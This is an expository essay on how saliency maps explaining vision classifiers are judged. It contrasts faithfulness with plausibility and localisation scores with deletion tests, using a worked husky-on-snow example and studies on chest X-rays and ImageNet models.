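# Judging saliency explanations of vision models, and whether a good explanation requires a model that reasons soundly

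## Saliency maps, faithful maps and sound models

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that scores how much each part of the image mattered to a vision model's output. A vision model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns something about it, such as a score for every label on a list ("husky", "wolf", "fire engine"). The network computes these scores from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why one photo scored high for "husky". Researchers use saliency maps to get a rough answer. A doctor might look at one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and an engineer might use one to find out why a classifier keeps failing.

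### How saliency methods work

The procedure that produces a map is a saliency method. Dozens exist, and even the five best-known ones compute quite different things.

The oldest of the five uses the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of a label's score with respect to each pixel and takes its size as the pixel's importance. A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot.

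Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a reference image $r$ (often plain black), fades it step by step into the real image $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way. Pixel $i$ receives

$$(x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(r + t\,(x - r)\big)\,dt,$$

where $F$ is the model's score, $\partial_i F$ is its derivative with respect to pixel $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real image. The values of all the pixels sum to $F(x) - F(r)$.

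*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works deeper in the network, at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids that show where certain learned patterns occur in the image. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that grid, sums the weighted grids and keeps the positive values, which gives a blurry heatmap over the image.

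LIME works without access to the model's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) cut the image into patches of similar pixels, greyed out random sets of patches, recorded the model's scores, and fitted a linear formula to the results. Each patch's coefficient in the formula is its value on the map.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players. They reveal the features one at a time, measure how much each one changes the expected output, and average those changes over every possible order.

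Two of these methods can disagree about the same output without either being wrong, and a single method can give different correct answers depending on the reference input it compares against. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, $f = x_1x_2$, at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally between the inputs. With the reference (1, 0), it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ has changed. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no such method is free of assumptions. Anyone who claims that a map is correct therefore has to say what the map compares the image with.

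### Correct outputs, sound reasoning, faithful maps

A person who looks at a map and nods is usually approving of several things at once, and they can come apart.

A model's output is correct when it matches the truth, as when a photo the model labels "husky" shows a husky. Its reasoning is sound when it reaches the output from evidence that bears on the question. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without bearing on the question. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. Ordinary training does not stop a network from relying on a shortcut, and the network will score well on test photos from the same source as the training data.

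A model's reasoning can be more or less sound. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that vision models base many decisions on a mix of relevant features and spurious ones, such as the water in pictures of ships.

A map is faithful when it correctly shows what the model relied on, whether or not the model should have relied on it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and the model's behaviour on one particular input. A map is plausible when it matches the evidence a person would expect, but a plausible map may not be faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns, about text models, that an explanation can persuade people and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

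Part of the literature uses "sound" to describe the map. Mucsányi and colleagues list "soundness/faithfulness/correctness" as a single property of explanations, so in their terms a model that reasons badly can still have a sound explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which is about the reasoning that language models write out, uses the word for reasoning that meets the proper standards. It notes that a faithful explanation does not strictly require sound reasoning, since a model can reason incorrectly. From here on, "sound" describes the model's reasoning, not the map, unless the text says otherwise.

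With the terms fixed, it is possible to find cases in which just one thing goes wrong.

A model can use relevant evidence and still miss the official label. Selvaraju and colleagues collected photos that VGG-16, a standard image classifier, had misclassified, and made saliency maps for the wrong labels. The maps made many of the mistakes look reasonable, and some of the mistakes came from ambiguous photos. These cases support the claim only if the maps were faithful, since the maps are the reason for thinking the model used relevant evidence.

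A model can reason badly even when its output is correct and its saliency map is accurate. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss a case that DeGrave and colleagues studied in 2021. Networks trained to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays did well on images held back from training. The saliency maps marked some lung tissue, but also the image edges and the laterality markers, the small letters that identify the sides of the body. The researchers confirmed that the maps were right about the markers by swapping them between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so the markers indicated the source and therefore the label. The networks' performance fell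 by about half on images from new hospitals.

Testing at new hospitals exposed that shortcut, but it may not expose every one. Oh and Jin suppose that a network relies on how the patient is positioned, and that positioning tracks the diagnosis in every population anyone can test. This network makes the same predictions as one that relies on the disease itself, so accuracy can't distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which feature a network uses, but no such patient appears in the data, so someone has to create the case.

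A saliency map can mislead even when the model reasons soundly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Suppose $x$ is good evidence and 1 is the right answer, so the model is sound. At $x = 2$, the output of 1 can only have come from $x$, but the gradient is 0, so a gradient map leaves $x$ blank. Integrated Gradients, starting from 0, includes the sloped section and gives $x$ the full 1. As Mucsányi and colleagues stress, the gradient gives the true rate at which the score responds to tiny changes, but it misleads a viewer who wants to know what produced the score.

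We can locate the fault in these cases because someone ran an intervention or wrote out the network explicitly. That is much harder when a saliency map of an ordinary network looks strange. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving saliency method and the side effects of altering the image.

### A husky on snow

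An invented example avoids that difficulty, since its weights are there to read. Take a photo of a husky standing on snow and divide it into three regions: head, body and snow. Each region counts as 1 when it is visible and 0 when someone has blanked it out. Two models score the photo for the label "husky":

- the sound model: 0.6 × head + 0.3 × body + 0.1 × snow
- the shortcut model: 0.1 × head + 0.9 × snow

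Both models classify the intact photo correctly, with a score of 1.0. When the same dog is on grass, the sound model still gives 0.9, but the shortcut model gives only 0.1. For an empty snowfield, the sound model gives 0.1 and the shortcut model gives 0.9. Even the sound model relies slightly on the snow, as real models tend to.

The idea comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom, so it misclassified a husky on snow as a wolf. The invented version pairs snow with huskies instead, so the shortcut gives the correct answer on the photo in question and the two models differ only in their reasoning.

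Both models are weighted sums, so the faithful map, measured against a photo with all three regions blank, consists of the weights: 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the sound model, and 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for the shortcut model. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all return these numbers, and a LIME fit that allows three coefficients recovers them. The map also depends on the reference. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's value is its weight times its distance from its average. If half the photos in a collection contain snow and the average photo is the reference, the snow's value under the shortcut model falls from 0.9 to 0.45. From here on, the reference is the blank photo.

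The last ingredient is a decoy map, a plausible map that does not depend on the model. It gives 0.5 to the head, 0.4 to the body and 0.1 to the snow. The absolute differences between these weights and the true ones add up to 0.2 for the sound model and 1.6 for the shortcut model, out of a possible 2. The decoy is nearly right about the sound model, but only by coincidence, since it would be the same for any model.

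### What a viewer sees in each case

Crossing the two models with the two kinds of map gives four cases. The output is "husky", and correct, in all of them.

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** | The dog lights up (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The viewer trusts the model, with good reason. | The wrong thing lights up, say the snow. The viewer suspects a model that is fine. |
| **Unsound model** | The snow lights up (0.1, 0, 0.9). The viewer sees a bad-looking map and can discover the shortcut. | The dog lights up (the decoy: 0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The viewer trusts a model that goes by snow. |

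The dangerous cell is the bottom right, where an unsound model has a map that looks right. The map looks almost the same as the one in the top left, so the viewer has no cue that anything is wrong. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) imagine a cancer detector that bases its prediction on irrelevant artefacts in the scan while the map highlights plausible tissue, so clinicians trust the prediction for the wrong reasons. Their other example is a map that highlights a cat when the model relied on the litter box.

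Some real saliency methods produce maps that barely depend on the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts how researchers at first judged new saliency methods largely by eye. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared properly trained networks with networks that had random weights or had learned from random labels. Several methods produced very similar-looking maps for all of them. Later work attributed some of this similarity to particular combinations of network, method and task, so the result does not discredit those methods in every setting. It does show that a sensible-looking map can come from a model that has learned nothing.

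The bottom left cell looks worse but is far more useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and their maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%, roughly as one would expect if the maps had correctly identified the shortcut.

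A viewer gets that benefit only by knowing which evidence should count. Everyone knows that snow does not make a dog a husky. In the X-ray case, however, Oh and Jin point out that the maps showed the laterality markers in the same way as the lung tissue, so viewers could not tell from the maps alone which feature was spurious. They also had to know where the images came from and what radiologists examine.

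At the top right, the viewer may make the opposite error and reject a good model. Plain gradients carry this risk. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that gradients vanish where the score has gone flat, and so can concentrate on irrelevant features. An unfaithful map can also lead the viewer to the right verdict by luck, as the decoy does over the sound model, but that map would have looked the same over the shortcut model.

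### What makes a map good?

Suppose the shortcut model comes with the map that highlights the snow. The map accurately shows bad evidence, so whether it is a good map depends on whether maps should be judged by the soundness of the model's reasoning. One view is that a good map points at the right evidence, so the snow map is a poor one. Selvaraju and colleagues asked that a "good" visual explanation localise the target category in the image, and localisation scores quantify this by measuring how far a map falls inside a region that people have marked. Another view is that a good map reports the model's reasoning correctly, sound or not, so the snow map is as good as a map can be. Deletion tests try to check this by blanking out the parts a map ranks highest and recording what happens to the model's score. The third view is that a good map is one that people can use. Mucsányi and colleagues,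 who say that what matters most is whether these methods actually help people, would want to know what viewers can do with the snow map that they couldn't do without it.

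## The view that a good map points at the right evidence

People often ask for an explanation to check a model against something they already know. A radiologist can see where the lesion is on a scan, and anyone can see which part of a photo is the dog. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes heatmaps as a way for physicians to see whether a model focuses on the areas they would or on irrelevant spots. If that is what maps are for, it seems natural to call a map good when it marks the right evidence. Map quality would then depend on how soundly the model reasons, because an accurate map of a model that identifies dogs by the snow around them will not mark the dog.

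A map must also make sense to the person reading it. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) study how people build a general understanding of a model from explanations of single outputs. They point out that the most correct explanation of an output is the literal trace of the model's computation, which is arguably also the least useful. A scatter of pixels is similarly unhelpful if nobody can relate it to the task, even if every pixel in it is accurate.

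Comparing a map with an annotation takes little work, too. Someone outlines the object once, and the outline serves for every model and saliency method. Many datasets already come with outlines, such as the boxes around objects in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photos. The comparison also leaves the photo and the model unchanged. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that tests which blank out pixels or retrain the network examine different inputs, or a different model, from the ones in use.

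This view assumes that capable models mostly use the evidence people use. A result in *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) supports that assumption. GLIMPSE is a saliency method for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in free text. In a deletion test on one such model, removing the patches that people had attended to when answering the same questions lowered the model's confidence in its own answer slightly more than removing the patches GLIMPSE ranked highest. The human attention maps came from a dataset published years before the model existed, so they could not have depended on it, yet by this test they identified the patches it needed better than GLIMPSE did.

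### How localisation scores work

A localisation score turns the comparison into a number. The simplest is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues described in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). It records a hit if the brightest point of the map lies on the annotated object, and a miss otherwise. The score for each kind of object is the proportion of hits.

Intersection over union uses more of the map. The researcher picks a threshold, keeps the set $S$ of pixels above it, and compares $S$ with the set $G$ of annotated pixels:

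$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}.$$

The result is 1 if the two regions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) adds two measures. Saliency coverage is the share of $S$ that lies in $G$, and ground truth coverage is the share of $G$ that lies in $S$.

Suppose an object fills 20 pixels, and the thresholded map marks 10 pixels, all of them on the object. Saliency coverage is 1, while ground truth coverage and IoU are both 0.5. The map may still be accurate. Arras and colleagues point out that a classifier may rely on only part of an object, in which case leaving out the parts it ignored lowers the map's IoU.

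They propose two measures that avoid both the threshold and the demand for full coverage. Relevance Mass Accuracy is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the mask, the annotated region:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} R_i}{\sum_{i} R_i},$$

where $R_i$ is the (non-negative) value the map gives to pixel $i$. Relevance Rank Accuracy looks only at the order of the pixels. If the mask has $K$ pixels, it takes the $K$ highest-ranked pixels of the map and reports what share of them fall in the mask.

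Arras and colleagues built a dataset to suit these measures. It contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple shapes placed at random on a plain grey surface, and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object matters to the answer, and the background carries no information, so the mask is that object. But when a question involves comparing or counting objects, they say there is no unique way to define which ones are relevant, and they supply several masks, from the narrowest reading to every object in the scene.

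### What a random map scores

None of these numbers means much without knowing what a map of pure noise would get. For Relevance Rank Accuracy the answer is exact. Take an image of $N$ pixels with a mask of $K$, and rank the pixels at random. Each of the top $K$ pixels has a chance of $K/N$ of lying in the mask, so on average $K \times K/N$ of them do. Dividing by $K$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rank accuracy}] = \frac{K}{N},$$

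which is the mask's share of the image. A random map therefore averages 0.6 on a close-up in which the dog fills 60% of the frame, and 0.05 when the dog is a small figure in the distance.

By the same reasoning, the chance level is $K/N$ for mass accuracy and for a strict pointing game. It is lower for IoU. If the mask covers a fraction $p$ of the image and a random map marks the same number of pixels, the expected IoU is about $p/(2-p)$, or 0.11 for a mask that covers a fifth of the image.

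The pointing game often counts near misses as hits. *There and Back Again* (2020) counts a hit if the brightest point is within 15 pixels of the annotation. For a 10 by 10 pixel target well inside a 224 by 224 image, this tolerance raises the chance of a random hit from 0.2% to 2.8%. Always pointing at the centre of the image is a better baseline than random pointing, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. In the original pointing game, this baseline scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photos, and 27.7% on the more cluttered COCO. A saliency method that scores 70% on PASCAL VOC is therefore barely better than always pointing at the centre.

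### The husky scores

We know the weights of both models in the husky example, so we can check a localisation score against them. The score is the share of the map's value that falls inside the animal, counting both the head and the body.

| Map | Head + body | Share inside the animal |
|---|---|---|
| True map of the sound model | 0.6 + 0.3 | 0.9 |
| True map of the shortcut model | 0.1 + 0 | 0.1 |
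| Decoy map, for either model | 0.5 + 0.4 | 0.9 |

As long as the maps are true, the score separates the sound model from the shortcut model, as its supporters want. But someone who uses it to choose between two maps of the shortcut model would pick the wrong one, because the decoy scores 0.9 and the true map scores 0.1. If the dog fills 40% of the photo, the true map scores even lower than random noise.

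The score is slightly inaccurate for the sound model too. Erasing the snow from that model's true map would raise the score from 0.9 to 1.0 but make the map less accurate.

### Chest X-rays and the missing diagnosis

With real networks, a low score is hard to interpret. A 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays had this problem. According to Harvard Medical School, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led the study, which tested seven saliency methods on ten findings that radiologists commonly look for.

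The test images were 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and these outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how well people agree with the reference. The team compared the saliency maps with the reference in the same way, using IoU as the main measure and a version of the pointing game as the second. The main comparison included only X-rays on which the network had detected the finding, so that wrong diagnoses did not lower the maps' scores.

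Grad-CAM did best among the seven methods, but its average IoU was still 24% below that of the second group of radiologists, and its average pointing game score was 29% below theirs. The IoU gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76%. But on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than double the radiologists'. The radiologists did not agree closely among themselves either. Their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

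The network could diagnose a finding accurately and still produce a poorly placed map. Support devices such as pacemakers and tubes were among the findings it detected most accurately, with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the average IoU for these devices was 0.163. Small and irregularly shaped findings generally scored worse, and the team suspected that this was partly because the maps were coarse. Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid was stretched over an X-ray usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square about 140 pixels across.

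The networks in the study used designs from 2015 and 2016, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the problem of interpreting such scores remains. Saporta and colleagues list three situations that would produce a low score: a network that relies on the wrong part of the image with a method that shows this correctly, a sound network with a method that misreports it, and a failure of both. They could not tell which applied to their results, and they advised against relying on saliency methods to judge which part of an image a model uses. The decoy adds a fourth situation, in which an unsound network and a bad method together produce a high score.

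### Faithful maps of implausible models

The main objection to localisation scores is that they penalise the map for what the model did. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that annotations record how people see the world and are independent of the model. A faithful map of a model that reasons differently from people will fail to match the annotation and score poorly, though this problem goes unnoticed when the model reasons as people do. An edge detector can score well in the pointing game even though it shows nothing about the model.

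Wang and Wang demonstrate this with a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Like the husky models, it is a weighted sum, so multiplying each weight by the value of its pixel gives the faithful map. The map's brightest pixel fell within the box around the digit every time, for a pointing game score of 100%. They then changed the weights of the top left corner pixel so that it added the same amount to every digit's score, and more than any other pixel did. This could not change the ranking of the digits, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pointing game score fell to 0%, although the map was as exact as before.

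The example is a little contrived. The corner adds equally to every score, so it does not affect the choice between a 7 and a 1, and a map of the difference between those two scores would leave the corner blank. Still, the map in the example correctly explains the quantity it is supposed to explain, and it gets the lowest possible mark.

Their other experiment uses an untrained VGG-16 with random weights, which classified about 0.1% of ImageNet photos correctly. Wang and Wang then altered the photos, too slightly for people to notice, to push the network towards the right label. Its accuracy rose to 99.96%, well above the 72.23% that the trained network reaches on ordinary photos. Grad-CAM picked out the objects neatly for the trained network but not for the untrained one. The untrained network had never learned anything about objects, so a map that highlighted them would have been suspicious,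 yet a localisation score would penalise Grad-CAM for missing them. Wang and Wang say only that the odd-looking maps may be faithful, which is fair, since the experiment has no known answer to check them against.

A newer form of the objection concerns vision-language models, which sometimes hallucinate, or describe things that are not there. Shen argues that scoring maps by their agreement with human attention over-penalises a map that follows a hallucination instead of the true evidence. In one case, a model asked to name the light source in a room answered that it was a ceiling fan with a built-in lamp, when the correct answer was the sun. The map highlighted the fan and almost ignored the sunlit window. That map would be useful to anyone trying to understand the mistake, but it would score badly against an annotation of the window.

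Shen also shows that a map can differ from human attention without anyone making a mistake. When asked what type of tennis court a photo showed, people looked mainly at the player, while the map highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered "clay". The map marked better evidence for this question than the people did, but it lost points because it didn't match where they looked.

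People who use localisation scores know about this problem. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) write that annotations show where a target is but not what evidence a model relies on, and that a faithful map will lose points if the classifier uses the target's surroundings. They still report pointing game and IoU scores, alongside deletion and insertion tests. They compare saliency methods on the same model, so differences in score must come from the methods. Combining coarse and fine layers of the network raised the pointing game score by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. This is good evidence that the maps are sharper, but it can't establish that they are more faithful.

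### Plausibility as a tie-breaker

Zhou and colleagues accept the objection that a model may use a spurious feature, in which case a correct explanation should align poorly with human expectations. But they keep a smaller role for the annotations, suggesting that between two equally correct explainers, the one that aligns better with expectations may be preferable because people will find it easier to understand.

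This seems right but limited. It gives no reason to prefer the decoy, which is much less correct than the shortcut model's true map, so the tie-break doesn't apply. It also requires a separate way to establish that two maps are equally faithful, which a localisation score can't provide.

Zhou and colleagues mention correcting the reader's expectations as a second way to make an explanation understandable. In their experiments on text, they expected a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews to give almost no weight to words like "the" and "of". They allowed these words weights between −0.05 and 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, but more than a third fell outside that range. Someone who picked the explanation that best fitted this expectation might never have found this out.

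### The score as a grade for the model

A bolder reply is to treat the score as a grade for the model rather than the map. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, averages IoU and pointing game results over a whole dataset and reports the average as a property of the model, next to its accuracy. On this reading, the shortcut model's score of 0.1 is correct, because the model relies on snow and the map showed that.

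They tested the idea on handwritten digits with a small coloured square added in the top left corner. In one training set the square's colour identified the digit, and in the other the colours were random. Both networks were over 98% accurate on test images in which the colour matched the digit. In the pointing game, the brightest point lay on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network trained with random colours, and in 4.8% for the network trained with matching colours. When the test images had random colours, the accuracy of the network trained with matching colours fell to 46.1%, which confirmed that it had relied on the square. The method is appealing because people could have noticed the problem from the low pointing score even if nobody had thought to check the square.

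The same approach identified a network that was supposed to detect smiles but had learned to go by hair colour. The brightest point on its maps was never on the mouth. But even for a comparison network trained on balanced data, the brightest point was on the mouth only 26.3% of the time, because the maps often marked the cheeks and eyes, which also show whether someone is smiling. Bang and colleagues then trained three networks on the same balanced data, all 92–93% accurate. The brightest point fell on the mouth 84% of the time for one, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, where it tended to fall on the nose. With the mouth as the mask, the third network would appear to rely on the wrong cue. All three scored above 99% when the mask covered all the skin of the face, but the brightest point can easily fall within a region that large.

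So the grade is reliable only if the mask contains all the legitimate evidence and no shortcuts. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises apples by their colour because every apple in its training data was red. The model gets full marks because the shortcut lies inside the apple. In their study of 195 ImageNet models, some models with low accuracy had high alignment, which they suggest such shortcuts might explain. They also found no correlation between a model's alignment and how well it adapted to a new set of small images when given one example per label.

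The larger assumption is that the maps are faithful, and about equally faithful for every model being graded. The evidence for this is mixed at best. In the ImageNet study, IoU scores ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image in patches, scored lower than convolutional networks, but their gradient maps were distinctively blocky, and Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups. Shen describes a similar dependence on method in vision-language models. An earlier study found a rank correlation of −0.20 between a model's saliency maps and human attention, and concluded that such models attend to very different parts of an image than people do. GLIMPSE gave +0.25 on the same dataset, though with a different model and perhaps different questions.

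Bang and colleagues acknowledge that saliency methods can mislead, but argue that averaging over many images evens out one-off errors. That works for random errors, but it can't correct a saliency method that favours the object regardless of what the model is doing, because that method makes the same error every time. Across a million photos like the husky's, the decoy would still put 0.9 of its weight on the dog for both the sound model and the shortcut model.

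## The view that a good map reports the model, sound or not

People who see saliency maps as reports judge a map by comparing it with the model it describes, not with the photo. In the same way, a blood test that correctly detects an infection is a good test, even though the result is bad news. By this standard, the shortcut model's true map is excellent and the decoy is poor.

Some useful maps cannot get a localisation score because the image does not contain the object the model detected. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows an example from a standard network that detected a cow in a photo of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the network made the mistake because its training data contained few black sheep.

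Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people notice a model's bad reasoning when a map shows it. They showed 27 graduate students ten outputs, eight of them correct, from the classifier they had trained to rely on snow, and 10 of the students said they trusted it. After the students saw the same photos with LIME maps, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photos twice without maps, so a second look may account for part of the change. Still, the maps seem to have helped by showing that the reasoning was bad, which a map that hid the snow could not have done.

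### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make this argument about models that process text, but it doesn't depend on text. They complain that researchers often conflate faithfulness and plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind in this case.

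Human ratings should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Explanations should not be scored against annotations of the right evidence either, since they must also explain wrong outputs. If users perform better with the explanations, that proves nothing about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and doubting the others, but no highlight would show what the model had relied on.

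The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) relays a blunter version of the warning: checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists plausibility and faithfulness as the two usual perspectives for evaluating explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg would rather have a graded measure of faithfulness than require explanations to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and a critic can always find a counterexample. A graded measure would indicate when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

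### Measures that remove parts of the image

Most graded measures remove part of the image and record how the model's score changes. They rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it. If it holds, removing the parts that a faithful map ranks highest should lower the score the most.

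The deletion test, in the form Petsiuk and colleagues gave it, removes parts one after another in the order of the map. Suppose the image has $n$ parts, $x_k$ is the image without the $k$ highest-ranked ones, and $f$ is the model's score for the label. The result is the area under the curve of the score, here built up from trapezoids:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_{k-1}) + f(x_k)}{2}.$$

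A low value is good, because it means that the score collapsed as soon as the top-ranked parts had gone. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. If $z_k$ is the image with only the top $k$ parts restored, then

$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(z_{k-1}) + f(z_k)}{2},$$

and a high value is good. The two tests can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that insertion suits maps that spread their weight widely, while deletion suits sharper ones.

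DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a simpler pair of measures for text, which carry over directly to images. If $r$ is the highlighted part of the input $x$, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score from removing $r$, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop from removing everything except $r$, so lower is better. That makes the name confusing, and Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) rename it "(in)sufficiency" in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model might answer "husky" with full confidence if it finds either a dog's head or snow. On a photo with both, an explanation that marks only the snow has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because the snow alone gives the full score. Its comprehensiveness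 is also 0, which is poor, because the dog's head keeps the score unchanged when the snow is removed.

DeYoung and colleagues used these measures alongside human annotations on seven text tasks, and the two kinds of score often ranked the same explanations differently. They compared LIME with attention weights, numbers inside a network that govern how much it draws on each word. In a reading comprehension task, attention agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.244 against 0.208 for LIME, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words that attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by only 0.036 on average, barely more than removing random words (0.029). For LIME the drop was 0.213. The drop was larger for LIME on all seven tasks, while attention agreed better with people on five of them. Both explanations described the same model on each task, so differences in the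 model's reasoning cannot explain the different rankings.

All four measures use only the order of the parts, or a choice of the top few. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also checks the values. Let $\phi$ be the map and $I$ a change to the image, drawn at random from some set of changes. Then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

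The first term, $I^{\top}\phi$, is the drop in the score predicted from the map, and the second is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, and 0 is perfect.

Researchers who use infidelity still have to choose which changes to make to the image. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar saliency methods are each the best possible by this measure for some choice of changes. The gradient is best for tiny changes to single pixels, and the Shapley value is best for a particular way of drawing random subsets of features. Infidelity therefore can't be used to decide which comparison a map ought to make, but researchers who use it have to state the one they chose.

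### The deletion test on the husky

The husky photo has three regions, so the deletion test takes three steps. The shortcut model (0.1 × head + 0.9 × snow) gives the intact photo a score of 1.0. Its true map ranks the snow first, then the head, then the body. Removing the snow lowers the score to 0.1, then removing the head lowers it to 0, and removing the body leaves it at 0. The three trapezoids under the score curve have average heights of 0.55, 0.05 and 0, and each is a third of the photo wide, so the area under the curve is 0.60 / 3 = 0.20.

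The decoy ranks the head first. Removing the head lowers the shortcut model's score by only 0.1, and removing the body doesn't change it, so the score stays at 0.9 until the snow is removed. The area is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.77.

| Model | Map | Order of removal | Score at each stage | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | True map | snow, head, body | 1.0, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.20 |
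| Shortcut | Decoy | head, body, snow | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.77 |
| Sound | True map | head, body, snow | 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 |
| Sound | Decoy | head, body, snow | 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 |

For the shortcut model, the test easily detects the decoy, which does worse than a random order's average of 0.50. Measuring the share of the map inside the animal gave the opposite result.

For the sound model, the true map and the decoy get identical scores, because both rank the head first, the body second and the snow last. Running the deletion test only on sound models therefore can't distinguish a faithful saliency method from one that ignores the model and draws a plausible picture. So a benchmark for saliency methods needs to include some models that reason badly and reward the maps that show the bad reasoning.

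Deletion scores can also mislead when compared across the two models. The shortcut model's true map scores 0.20 and the sound model's true map 0.33, although both are exact. The shortcut model relies almost entirely on one region, so its output drops sharply at the first removal. The sound model relies on both the head and the body, and no order of removal could bring its deletion area below 0.33. The test therefore gives better scores to models that rely on few regions, and anyone who compared average scores between models might conclude that the shortcut model had the better maps. The scores are comparable only between maps of the same model. Switching to insertion would not help, because for a weighted sum like these models, with a full score of 1, the insertion area is 1 minus the deletion area.

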